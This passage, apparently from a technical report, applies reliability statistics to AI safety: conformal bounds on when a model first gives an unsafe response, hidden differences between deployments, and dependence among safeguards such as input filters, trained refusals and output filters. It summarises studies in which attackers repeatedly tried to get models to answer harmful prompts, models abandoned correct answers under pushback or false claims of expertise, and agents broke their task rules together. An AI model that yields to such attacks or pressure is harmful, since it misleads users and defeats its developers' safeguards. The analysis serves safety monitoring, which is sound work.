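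There are probably too few comparable AI deployments to do this today. The public records lack exposure, and companies don't usually let a service run until every safeguard has broken. Thousands of copies of one assistant share a model, so developers can learn much about that version from them but little about how versions differ. A company that releases a version every two months would need more than three years to collect data on 19 versions. Enough data does exist for smaller units, such as prompts and conversations, because developers can easily generate them.

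### Bounds for prompts

Davidov and colleagues don't need their fitted quantiles to be accurate. They define a prompt's time-to-unsafe-sampling as the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response is unsafe independently with probability p, this number follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The definition still applies when responses depend on one another, as when an attacker adapts a prompt after each refusal.

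The aim is to set a lower bound for each new prompt so that 90% of prompts produce no unsafe response before reaching their bound. The bound could serve as a usage limit or as a signal that a prompt needs stronger checks. Computing it for a new prompt takes one pass through a regression model and no sampling from the language model.

The 10% quantile from their quantile regression would be the bound if the regression were perfect. It isn't, so they use their separate set of calibration prompts to find a quantile level that works. Methods that use held-out cases to correct a forecast in this way are called conformal, and the range of 19 past systems is one of the simplest examples.

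The difficulty is the amount of sampling required. If the candidate bound for a prompt is 1,000 responses, checking it can take 1,000 responses, and there may be thousands of prompts. Davidov and colleagues therefore set a total sampling budget and give each calibration prompt a limit in advance. A prompt with no unsafe response by its limit is censored at that limit. The limit may depend on the prompt but not on the responses, because otherwise the set of censored prompts would be biased.

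For each candidate level τ, they estimate how often the bound would fail:

estimated miss rate = (1/m) × (sum of w over the prompts that were sampled far enough and produced an unsafe response before the bound).

Here m is the number of calibration prompts, and the weight w is 1 divided by the chance that a prompt's limit was at least as high as its bound. The weights make up for the prompts that weren't checked. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts, each with a one-in-four chance of being sampled up to its bound, and 20 of those checked produce an unsafe response before their bounds. Each of the 20 stands for four prompts, so the estimated miss rate is 4 × 20/1,000, or 8%. The method raises τ, which raises the bounds, as long as the estimate stays at or below 10%.

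Large weights make the estimate erratic because a few checked prompts stand for many. A simple design that draws the limits at random, regardless of the prompt, often stops short of a high bound and so produces large weights. Davidov and colleagues instead either skip a prompt or sample it up to a fairly low estimated quantile, subject to a cap (they suggest the 20% quantile for a 90% target). They set each prompt's chance of being sampled to make the average weight as small as the budget allows. A prompt that needs four times as many responses as another gets half the chance of being sampled, unless either chance has reached 1.

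Their theorem guarantees that coverage is at least 90% minus a margin of

√((2γ² + 5)/m × ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the largest possible weight and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky calibration set breaks the guarantee. It holds for any language model and any quality of quantile regression. The margin can be large, though. With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%, it is about 3 percentage points if every prompt is fully checked (γ = 1), and about 18 points if γ is 10.

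The theorem would be of little use for whole deployments. With 20 deployments as the calibration set, the margin exceeds 100 points even without censoring, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 2,100 deployments. The range of 19 past systems needs far fewer because its 90% coverage is an average over all the sets of 19 that a developer might have collected, and the range from one particular set can cover much less.

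### The test on toxic text

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences designed to measure how toxic a model's writing is. They gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and had it write the rest. The classifier Detoxify labelled a completion unsafe if its toxicity score exceeded 0.5. The experiment used about 30 million responses, most of them to fit the quantile regression, which needed 500 for each of nearly 50,000 prompts.

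The optimized design's coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every budget and varied little across five runs. Larger budgets gave higher bounds, which are more useful. The uncorrected quantile regression gave bounds that were lower than they needed to be. At small budgets, the design with random limits gave bounds that were invalid and varied a lot.

The uncorrected regression did not reach valid coverage on simulated data, where the true probabilities were known. So a fitted quantile can be too cautious on one dataset and unreliable on another, and developers need a calibration set to tell which they have.

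Davidov and colleagues acknowledge the method's three main limits. One is the assumption that the calibration prompts and the new ones come from the same distribution, which fails when users change what they ask.

The coverage is also an average over prompts. If one prompt in ten is about weapons, and the bounds hold for only 45% of those prompts but 95% of the rest, the average coverage is still 90%. For the same reason, a developer can't assume 90% coverage among just the prompts with the highest bounds.

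Finally, the guarantee covers the time until the classifier, Detoxify, first flags a completion, which may differ from the time until a person would object. If Detoxify misses half of the toxic completions, then for prompts that rarely produce them, the first toxic completion will tend to arrive in about half the recorded time, and the bounds will be too high. This difference matters more for serious failures than for rude text, because reliably labeling help with weapons or cyberattacks requires experts, who are scarce.

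A developer could apply the same approach to the chatbot by replacing the prompt with the record of which safeguard broke and when. But the developer lacks the calibration set, which would have to contain many services that lost a safeguard and were then followed under limits fixed in advance.

### Scoring a run of forecasts

Developers who issue forecasts regularly can check their intervals by counting how many failures fall inside them. This check is slow because it would take about 120 independent forecasts to distinguish a true coverage of 82.5% from the stated 90%, even accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the difference.

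Software reliability researchers faced this problem in the 1980s. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) point out that different models can make very different predictions for the same program. They present techniques that let users judge which model is predicting well on their own data, rather than trying to find the best model in general.

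The u-plot is one way to check forecasts against the times when failures happened. For each failure, u is the forecast probability that it would happen by the time it did. A failure at the forecast median has u = 0.5, and one at the 95% quantile has u = 0.95. If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The u-plot shows the share of values at or below each level, which should then follow the diagonal. A curve above the diagonal means that failures came earlier than forecast, and a curve below it means later.

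Navarro and Buono's electronic components provide a small example. We can use a plug-in exponential to forecast each failure from the second to the 12th, based on all the failures before it. The first four values of u are 0.94, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.98, all high. Of the 11 values, five are above 0.75, when we would expect two or three, and two fall outside the range from 0.05 to 0.95. With exact forecasts, the first four are 0.74, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.93, only two of the 11 are above 0.75, and one falls outside the range. Eleven forecasts are too few to prove anything, but the plug-in errors are in the direction expected from theory.

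Brocklehurst and colleagues use the u-plot to correct forecasts as well as assess them. If 95% of past failures had u below 0.994, as expected for plug-in forecasts based on three exponentially distributed failure times, the forecaster should use the 99.4% quantile as the 95% one. The calibration bootstrap makes the same correction by simulating from an assumed family of distributions. Because the u-plot uses real outcomes instead, it can also correct for a wrong family, provided that the errors are consistent.

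Errors that change over time can cancel out in a u-plot. A forecaster who predicts failures too late one year and too early the next may have a perfect plot. Abdel Ghaly (1986) pairs the u-plot with a y-plot, which uses the values of u in the order they occurred and so can show a trend.

Brocklehurst and colleagues use a likelihood ratio to choose between two forecasters. After each failure, they divide the probability density that one forecast gave to the actual time by the density that the other gave, and multiply the result into a running product. For the electronic components, the product favours the Pareto model by 2.4 to 1 after the seventh failure, but the exponential by 1.8 to 1 by the 12th. Neither figure is strong evidence, and a developer who chose a model after seven failures would probably have chosen the one that later predicted badly.

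Intervals also need to be scored on width, since anyone can reach 90% coverage by making them wide enough. A common score is the interval's length plus a penalty if the failure falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the failure to the nearer end. Lower scores are better. If the fourth hospital incident came on day 50, the plug-in interval would score 44 and the exact one 75. If it came on day 100, the plug-in interval would score about 360 and the exact one still 75. This score is 20 times the sum of the check losses at the two ends, so it rewards forecasters for reporting the quantiles they believe.

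All of these checks can mislead if the developer leaves out systems that haven't failed yet. Suppose many chatbots each lost a safeguard at hour 20, and the forecast median of hour 143 is correct. At hour 143, half of the chatbots will have failed, all with u below 0.5. If the developer scores only those, a correct forecast will seem to predict failure much too late. The chatbots still running belong in the record too, each with u known only to be above 0.5.

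## When components can be treated as identical

Every interval so far relies on the components having the same distribution of failure times, whether the developer knows that distribution or estimates it. People sometimes mean something else when they call components identical, so a developer can easily check one property and then rely on another.

### Four meanings of "identical"

For the 20 hospitals that run copies of one AI assistant, "identical" could stand for any of these claims:

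| Claim | Meaning for the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Same distribution | Before launch, every copy has the same chance of lasting any given number of days |
| Same realised risk | Every copy actually fails at the same rate |
| Constant hazard | A copy's risk of failing tomorrow doesn't depend on how long it has run |
| Exchangeability | Swapping the hospitals' names would not change the probability of any pattern of failures |

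Navarro and colleagues' theorem on whole systems and the beta result for groups both rely on a shared distribution. Neither requires equal realised risks or a constant hazard, although most of the worked examples assumed both to keep the arithmetic short.

Copies of the assistant can have the same lifetime distribution even when their underlying risks differ. Suppose the assistant fails more often where staff phrase their questions loosely, and nobody has measured this. Each hospital then has its own hidden failure rate, drawn from the same population of rates. Before launch, the developer has no reason to expect one copy to outlast another, so all 20 lifetimes have the same distribution. Yet some copies may be 100 times as risky as others, even if each has a constant hazard.

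Exchangeable copies always share a distribution, but copies that share a distribution aren't always exchangeable. If the copies at hospitals 1 and 2 run on the same server and the copy at hospital 3 runs on another, the first two will tend to fail together. Swapping the names of hospitals 2 and 3 then changes the probability that the copies at 1 and 2 fail on the same day.

Exchangeable copies can also depend on one another. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) models several AI agents in a setting where each task has a hidden difficulty that affects all of them. The agents' completion times are dependent unless the difficulty is known, because one slow agent suggests that the others will be slow too. The range of 19 past systems in the previous section works for exchangeable systems even if they depend on one another in this way.

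The assumption that the copies are identical fails when the developer knows of a difference between them. If ten hospitals let the assistant recommend chemotherapy doses and ten others use it only for discharge letters, the developer should expect the two groups of copies to run for different lengths of time before failing, so no single reliability function describes all 20.

### What hidden differences do to a forecast

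Suppose half of a large set of deployments have a mean life of 20 days and half have a mean life of 2,000, each with a constant hazard, and nobody can tell which is which. At launch the average failure rate is (1/20 + 1/2,000)/2, or about 2.5% a day. An analyst who fits an exponential distribution to this initial rate gets a mean life of 39.6 days. The true reliability function is

R(t) = ½e^(−t/20) + ½e^(−t/2,000).

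| Share of deployments that will have failed | Exponential forecast | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| 25% | Day 11 | Day 14 |
| 50% | Day 27 | Day 68 |
| 75% | Day 55 | Day 1,386 |
| 90% | Day 91 | Day 3,219 |

The forecast is good for the earliest failures but useless for later ones. Fragile deployments account for 98% of the failures in the first 27 days, but they make up only 8% of the deployments still running on day 50 and less than 1% on day 100. As they fail, the observed hazard falls from 2.5% a day at launch to 0.4% on day 50 and 0.08% on day 100, although no individual deployment has become safer. The next batch of deployments would start at 2.5% a day again, which would surprise a developer who had concluded that the assistant becomes safer after a few weeks.

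The beta result still holds in this example if the analyst uses the true R(t). The mistake was to assume that a mixture of exponential lifetimes is itself exponential.

Smaller differences do less harm. This table repeats the calculation for other pairs of equal-sized groups, and shows how many times later the true quantiles are than the exponential ones:

| Failure rate of the fragile half, as a multiple of the other half's | Median | 95% quantile |
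|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 1.1 times later | 1.4 times later |
| 10 | 1.4 times later | 4.2 times later |
| 100 | 2.5 times later | 39 times later |

A developer who wants only the median can probably ignore a two- or threefold difference in risk between components, but the late end of a prediction interval is much more sensitive to that difference.

### A gamma mixture gives a Pareto distribution

Real deployments are unlikely to fall into just two types. Statisticians often describe hidden rates with a gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates and has two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/b, and a smaller a means the rates vary more relative to that average. This is called a gamma frailty model, where frailty is a hidden multiplier on a unit's hazard.

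1. A deployment with failure rate λ survives to time t with probability e^(−λt).

2. The gamma density of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Multiplying it by the survival probability gives λ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)λ). This has the same form, with b + t in place of b, so the rates of the deployments still running at time t also follow a gamma distribution.

3. Adding up over all values of λ gives the share of deployments that survive to t, which is R(t) = (b/(b + t))^a. This is a Pareto distribution.

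4. The average rate among the survivors, and therefore the observed hazard, is a/(b + t). It starts at a/b and has halved by time b.

With a = 2 and b = 1, R(t) is 1/(1 + t)², the Pareto example that Navarro and Buono used for groups. Their heavy-tailed lifetimes would arise if each unit's hazard were constant over time but hazards differed between units.

For the hospitals, the estimated mean life of 252 days corresponds to an average rate of 1/252 per day. Suppose the rates in fact follow a gamma distribution with this average and a = 2, so that b is about 503 days. The beta result then gives these forecasts as of day 40, treating the parameters as exact:

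| Incident | Median, equal rates | 90% interval, equal rates | Median, gamma rates | 90% interval, gamma rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Day 50 | Day 41 to 84 | Day 51 | Day 41 to 90 |
| 12th | Day 214 | Day 134 to 334 | Day 265 | Day 151 to 471 |
| 20th | Day 850 | Day 499 to 1,501 | Day 2,215 | Day 848 to 9,396 |

The forecast for the next incident barely changes, but the interval for the last one becomes more than eight times as long and ends after nearly 26 years. The developer can't use the three incidents on record to choose between the columns, because those incidents are only 1.03 times as probable with equal rates as with gamma rates.

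### Does the risk to an AI agent fall as it works?

Researchers have disagreed about this point using data on AI agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then records whether an agent succeeds. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

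In February 2026, Ord withdrew this hypothesis and concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted Weibull distributions to the same kind of data. The shape parameter was about 0.6 for most AI agents, significantly below 1 for every AI model, and 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the agent in the example would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

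That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved. Any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, provided that some tasks are harder than others. Even a hazard that rises within every task could produce the same curve. (Ord had noted in 2025 that averaging over different rates can make the overall hazard seem to fall.)

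Repeated runs of the same task suggest that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent. According to Zhao, an earlier analysis by Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Zhao used the runs to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard λ, two runs of length t both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), the same as one run of length 2t. Two runs on a one-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as a single run on a two-hour task. The matching length is more than two hours if the hazard falls during a task and less if it rises. For the leading models, the typical match was about 79 minutes in one data release and 86 in the other, which points to a rising hazard.

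The evidence for a rising hazard is uneven. Using only pairs of runs from separate batches, Zhao could reject a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in the older release, but for only three of five in the newer one. Using only the newer release's tasks that people had been timed on, Zhao could not reject it for any of the ten leading models. None of the main analyses clearly supported a falling hazard.

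The comparison also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. This assumption failed when Zhao tested it on chains of simple arithmetic. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. METR's data therefore can't show whether an agent's risk rises or falls as it works. In early incident records, a falling hazard across many different tasks or deployments is still weak evidence that any one of them is getting safer.

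Attacks on safeguards show a mixture more directly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it would with a constant hazard. The average over prompts fell much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. Meta's Llama 3 8B was the exception because attackers got it to answer every prompt within their budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the fall.

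The effect can be large. If prompts' attack success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first attempt would break half the prompts. The hundredth would break about 1% of those that had survived the first 99. A tester who saw only the average success rate on each attempt might think the model had become more resistant under attack.

### From copies of one model to unlike safeguards

Copies of one model with the same settings are the strongest candidates for identical components because they run the same weights and code, but their tasks can still differ. Zhao ran Qwen3-8B with the same settings on two fresh, identically generated sets of 100 arithmetic problems. Its failure rate on the last six steps of a 24-step task was 1.8% on one set and 5.4% on the other.

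Two copies that each handle thousands of varied queries a day probably have similar failure rates, because easy and hard queries average out. If each copy instead repeats a single job, its failure rate will be the rate for that job. If the hospitals use the assistant for the same range of work, it is reasonable to start by assuming that their risks are drawn from one distribution, but it is much more doubtful that their actual risks are equal.

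Changing the tools or the users weakens the case further. In Zhao's experiments, giving the model a longer task raised its failure rate on the same six steps from 1.8% to 13.4%. Across all the opening steps, most of the effect came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on steps in a longer task than on the same steps in a shorter one. Pan and colleagues accept reliability evidence only for the configuration that produced it. By that standard, an agent with access to a hospital's prescribing system and the same agent without it belong in separate groups until data show that their failure times are alike.

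Models from different makers should start in separate groups. The California test records of self-driving cars offer a measured example. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, give these figures for disengagements, or switches out of autonomous mode:

| Maker | Vehicles | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per thousand miles |
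|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191 | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98 | 58 | 0.593 |

Pooling the four makers gives 0.112 disengagements per thousand miles, mostly because Waymo drove so far. At that rate, Zoox would have had 11 disengagements over its mileage, but it had 58. Some of the gap may reflect where the cars drove and how readily their drivers took over. But Cruise and Zoox both tested in San Francisco, and Cruise's rate was a fifth of Zoox's.

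The three safeguards of the chatbot are the least alike. Suppose, more realistically than before, that the input filter has a mean life of 50 hours under attack, the trained refusal 100 hours and the output filter 1,000 hours. Their lifetimes are exponential and independent, and the serious failure still requires all three to break. These are the forecasts after a first break at hour 20:

| Safeguard that broke | Chance that it breaks first | Median hour of serious failure | 90% interval |
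|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 65% | 714 | 109 to 3,016 |
| Trained refusal | 32% | 713 | 89 to 3,016 |
| Output filter | 3% | 111 | 38 to 324 |

An analyst who knew only how often first breaks occur, and treated the safeguards as identical, would estimate a mean life of 97 hours for each. The analyst would then forecast the serious failure at a median of hour 139, with an interval from hour 44 to hour 376. If the input filter broke first, the serious failure has a 71% chance of coming after this interval. The forecast puts the failure too late if the output filter broke first, and the developers don't know that they have lost most of their protection.

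### Conversations with different risks

*Time-To-Inconsistency* gives the most detailed evidence so far on how failure times differ in language models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. They kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct, then challenged that answer up to eight times. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to false claims of expertise. They counted a conversation as failed when the model first gave an inconsistent answer, and as censored if it had not failed by round 8. The data covered 36,951 turns.

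The researchers fitted six statistical models and compared low-, medium- and high-risk conversations under each. Median survival was 4.1 to 4.6 rounds in the high-risk group, 6.2 to 6.8 in the medium-risk group, and close to 8 or beyond the end of the test in the low-risk group. The high-risk group's hazard was 1.87 to 2.67 times that of the low-risk group, depending on the statistical model, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

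A ratio of this size adds little error to the median forecast for a randomly chosen conversation, as the earlier table shows. It matters more to an operator who can see which group a conversation belongs to. One fitted model was used as a monitor that raised an alert when the predicted risk over the next two rounds was high. It raised an alert before failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, and in 19% of the 52 that lasted all eight rounds. The test used finished conversations, so nobody acted on the alerts.

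The study's claims about cumulative drift contradict each other as stated. The study defines high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative drift, meaning the total change in subject between successive prompts. Elsewhere the researchers conclude that cumulative drift protects a conversation, extending its expected life by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The groups' medians also vary with the statistical model used, which would be odd if drift alone defined the groups. The researchers may instead have sorted conversations by each model's predicted risk. The protective effect is itself doubtful, since a conversation has to last a long time to accumulate much drift.

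The ratio between different conversations' hazards also changed over time. The Cox model, a standard tool for comparing hazards, assumes that this ratio is constant. That assumption failed for abrupt changes between prompts (p = 0.03) and, more clearly, for the terms that let drift affect each language model differently (p = 0.003). A developer therefore can't safely forecast one language model's survival curve by multiplying another's hazard by a constant.

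### Checking for differences

The easiest check can be done before any failures occur. The developer lists what differs between deployments, including the model version, tools, permissions, users and typical workload, and groups the deployments accordingly. Grouping them only after seeing which ones failed would exaggerate the differences between groups.

Once failures occur, the developer can plot a survival curve for each group. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* describes one way to do this for AI agents, using Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share still running at each step and allow for censoring. It also uses a regression to estimate how each experimental factor changes the hazard.

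These comparisons need more failures than early records usually contain. Under proportional hazards, a standard test on two equal-sized groups needs about 33 failures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 2.67, and about 80 failures for a ratio of 1.87. With three incidents in 20 hospitals, a test that finds no difference provides almost no evidence about whether one exists.

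Hidden differences between copies can show up in the gaps between failures. The developer multiplies each gap by the number of copies running during it. For the hospitals this gives 20 × 10, 19 × 15 and 18 × 15, or 200, 285 and 270 copy-days. If all the copies have the same constant hazard, these products have the same average throughout. In the mixture of 20-day and 2,000-day deployments, the products would start at around 40 copy-days and end at around 2,000. Rising products may mean that the fragile copies have dropped out or that every copy has become safer, and the developer can't tell which from the gaps alone.

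Repeated minor failures can show whether deployments have the same failure rate. Suppose 20 equally used deployments keep running after minor errors and average two errors a month. If they all have the same constant rate and errors occur independently, the variance of their monthly counts should also be about two. If the rates instead follow a gamma distribution with shape parameter a, the variance is m + m²/a, where m is the average count. With a = 2, the variance would be four. For 20 deployments, a variance more than about 1.6 times the mean would be surprising if the rates were equal.

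Hong and colleagues use the same idea to test for differences between vehicles from one maker. They multiply each vehicle's rate by a hidden gamma-distributed factor and adjust for its mileage. Pan and colleagues warn that field records can vary more than a simple count model allows, and recommend widening the uncertainty to match. Errors that come in bursts or share a cause also raise the variance, so a high variance is a reason to look at the individual deployments before deciding what explains it.

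### Forecasting when the components differ

If the developer can identify the groups, the usual remedy is to stratify, giving each group its own distribution. *Helpful to a Fault* stratifies a Cox model by harmful request, so each request has its own baseline hazard, but all requests share the coefficients for the factors under study.

The first failure in the whole set is then the earliest across the groups. With ten 20-day deployments and ten 2,000-day ones, there is a 99% chance that the first failure is in the fragile group, so the developer can forecast its timing well while knowing very little about the other group. However, stratifying leaves less data for each group. Splitting the hospitals in two would leave one group with at most one incident, and an exact interval based on one failure is extremely wide.

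If a system's components are not identical, each needs its own reliability function. Navarro and colleagues say that their prediction method extends to this case, though the expressions are more complicated. For the chatbot, this means estimating three distributions instead of one and recording which safeguard broke as well as when.

Fitting a mixture is an option when the groups are hidden, but it needs a long record, and a model that fits most of the data well may still forecast the extremes badly. Ord compares two curves that fit METR's results about equally well but differ twentyfold on the length of task an agent would complete 99% of the time. That part of the curve matters most for rare early failures.

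When none of this is possible, the developer can still give a lower bound. In a coherent system, making a component more durable never makes the system fail sooner, so the developer can treat every component as if it were as fragile as the weakest. Suppose each of the chatbot's safeguards has a constant hazard, they fail independently, and none has a mean life below 50 hours. After a break at hour 20, there is then at least a 95% chance that the serious failure comes after hour 33, whichever safeguard broke. Navarro and colleagues mention lower bounds as a fallback for large systems built from modules.

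The bound depends on the 50-hour figure, which must come from tests of the safeguards. It is also very cautious, since the corresponding figure is hour 109 if the input filter was the one that broke. The developer can use the bound to decide how soon to repair the broken safeguard, but it doesn't give a date by which a serious failure is likely to have happened.

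## When failures are not independent

The beta result for groups requires failures to follow a common distribution and to be independent. Copies of one model best meet the first requirement because they are nearly identical, but for the same reason they are the most likely to violate the second. If an unusual drug name leads the assistant at one hospital to recommend a dangerous dose, the same name will probably cause the same error at the other 19.

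Failures may be dependent because the components all face the same unusually skilled attackers, because a single event breaks all of them, or because one failure makes the next more likely. The effect on a forecast depends on which of these applies and on the structure of the system. In some systems, dependence makes the predicted failure later.

### Copulas

A copula turns the separate reliabilities of several components into the probability that they all survive. For two independent components with reliabilities u and v, the copula is simply u × v. The Clayton copula, a common choice for components that tend to fail or last together, has a parameter that sets the strength of the dependence. With the parameter at 1, it is

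C(u, v) = uv/(u + v − uv).

If two safeguards have exponential lifetimes averaging 100 hours, each has a 61% chance of surviving 50 hours of attack. With independent failures, there is a 37% chance that both survive and a 15% chance that both fail. Under the Clayton copula, these figures rise to 44% and 22%. Each safeguard's own lifetime distribution is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested them separately could not tell the cases apart.

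With a parameter of 1, a safeguard's hazard is twice as high if its partner failed at a given hour as it would be if the partner had lasted beyond that hour. The same copula arises when both safeguards' hazards share a hidden gamma-distributed multiplier, such as the attackers' unknown skill. An early failure of one safeguard then suggests that the attackers are skilled, which raises the estimated hazard for the other.

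### A worked example, corrected

The theorem on whole systems allows for dependence, provided that the developer knows the copula. Navarro and colleagues illustrate this in their preprint with a system structured like the service with a trained refusal and two tiers. A Clayton copula with parameter 1 links the two tiers, and the refusal is independent of both. They conclude that dependence shortens the system's remaining life after an immediate first failure, from 0.833 of a component's mean life to 0.5. But their formulas have 1 − u where the copula gives 2 − u, and the corrected calculation shows that dependence lengthens the remaining life.

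Suppose the first failure happens at time 0, and let v be a component's reliability at a later time y.

1. As before, a tier fails first two times in three, and the service then survives with probability v.

2. Otherwise the refusal fails first, and both tiers must survive. Putting v in both places in the copula gives v/(2 − v), compared with v² for independent tiers.

3. The service therefore survives to y with probability (2/3)v + (1/3)v/(2 − v).

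4. For exponential lifetimes with a mean of 1, adding this up over all y gives an expected remaining life of (2 + ln 2)/3, or 0.898.

The median rises from 0.543 to 0.585. The 90% interval runs from 0.039 to 2.82, compared with 0.039 to 2.63 for independent components.

The preprint attributes its lower figure to dependence between the tiers, since an early failure of one makes an early failure of the other likely. The tiers are linked in this way, but the second failure doesn't affect the service, which has already lost the pair. Dependence matters only when the refusal fails first, and then it helps, because two components that must both work are more likely to do so if they tend to work or fail together.

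The effect is the opposite for components that back each other up. In the table, the same copula links all three of the chatbot's safeguards, and we assume a mean life of 100 hours and a first break at hour 20.

| System | Failures | Median hour of serious failure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and two tiers | Independent | 74 | 24 to 283 |
| Refusal and two tiers | Tiers dependent | 80 | 24 to 304 |
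| Three parallel safeguards | Independent | 143 | 45 to 388 |
| Three parallel safeguards | All dependent | 89 | 34 to 223 |

The chatbot's developers would have over a third less time than they predicted before the first serious failure, and they could not have learned this by testing the three safeguards separately. They also can't correct for dependence by predicting an earlier failure for every system, because that would be wrong for the two-tier service.

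### One event that breaks everything

Under the Clayton copula, components rarely fail at the same moment. Each of two safeguards has about a 1% chance of failing in the first hour of attack. The chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 2 in 10,000 under the copula. If instead a tenth of each safeguard's hazard comes from events that break both, the chance is 11 in 10,000.

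Statisticians call such an event a common shock. For a chatbot it could be a jailbreak that works on every layer, or a configuration error that switches them all off. Let s be the share of each component's hazard that comes from the shock. With n components of equal hazard, the shock arrives at rate s and the other failures at a total rate of n(1 − s), both measured in units of one component's hazard. The chance that the first event takes out everything is therefore

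s/(n(1 − s) + s).

For three safeguards, this is 0.1/2.8 (3.6%) when s is 10% and 0.5/2 (25%) when s is 50%. The other columns below show the forecasts at launch and after one safeguard has broken alone at hour 20.

| Share of hazard from the shock | Chance that the first event breaks all three | Hour by which 5% of services have failed, as forecast at launch | Median after one break at hour 20 | 90% interval after that break |
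|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46 | 143 | 45 to 388 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 34 | 140 | 41 to 387 |
| 50% | 25% | 10 | 123 | 30 to 380 |

Shocks affect the early part of the forecast most. When a shock destroys a service outright, there is also no earlier failure to predict from. A developer who checks forecasts only on services that first lost a single safeguard would leave out all of these cases, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they are.

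Adding copies does little to reveal a shock, meaning an event that would hit every copy, such as a faulty update to a drug database they all use. By day 40 the 20 hospitals had logged 755 copy-days of evidence about failures that affect only one copy, but only 40 days of evidence about shocks. Even if shocks came every 13 days on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

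Redundancy does not remove the risk either. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates the failure rate that a majority vote approaches as more samples from an AI model are added. If each sample fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between samples is 0.12, that rate is 0.7% when the correlation comes from a common shock that makes all the samples fail together. Other forms of dependence with the same correlation could raise it to as much as 3.1%.

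Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, model three AI agents that read chemical hazard statements from a regulator's web pages and vote on the result. They include a common shock, which makes all three agents fail together, and express it as a fraction of the strongest agent's failures. If that fraction is 100%, the three together can never be more reliable than the strongest one alone. In their case, raising it from zero to 100% increased the upper estimate of the system's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because the strongest agent hardly ever failed.

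Their data also show how a small sample can mislead. On substances with several hazard statements, one of the two weaker agents failed in 7 of 69 runs and the other in 30 of 70. If those failures were independent, both agents would have failed together in about three runs, and the vote would have failed each time, but it failed only once. All seven of the first agent's failures came from a single substance, so ten runs on each of seven substances gave much less information about dependence than 70 separate tests would have.

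### How often AI models fail together

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Copies of a language model have far more in common than those programs did.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured joint failure directly. One agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed its work to a second. Fixed code, not an AI judge, checked whether each agent had followed its rules. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from another company. Each pairing ran 6,000 tasks.

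| Second agent | Both failed | Expected if independent | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% |
| Smaller model, same company | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% |
| Model from another company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% |

Changing companies did not make joint failure more common, although the last column seems to suggest it did. The smaller model was weaker and failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowers its percentage. The odds ratio avoids this distortion. It compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for two models from one company and 110 for models from different companies. Changing the model weakened the association between failures but left it very strong. Changing the company as well made no clear difference,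 since the gap between 130 and 110 could easily be chance.

Part of the association could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran copies in parallel without access to each other's work, and both copies still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

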